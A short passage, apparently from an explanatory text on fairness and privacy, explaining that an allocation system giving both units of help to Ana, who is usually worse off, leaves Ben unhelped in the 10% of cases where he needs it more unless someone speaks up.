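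This still leaves some disadvantage to privacy. In the example with two units of help, the system would give both to Ana, who is worse off than Ben in about 90% of cases like theirs. In the other 10%, Ben needs the help more but does not get it unless he or someone else says so.
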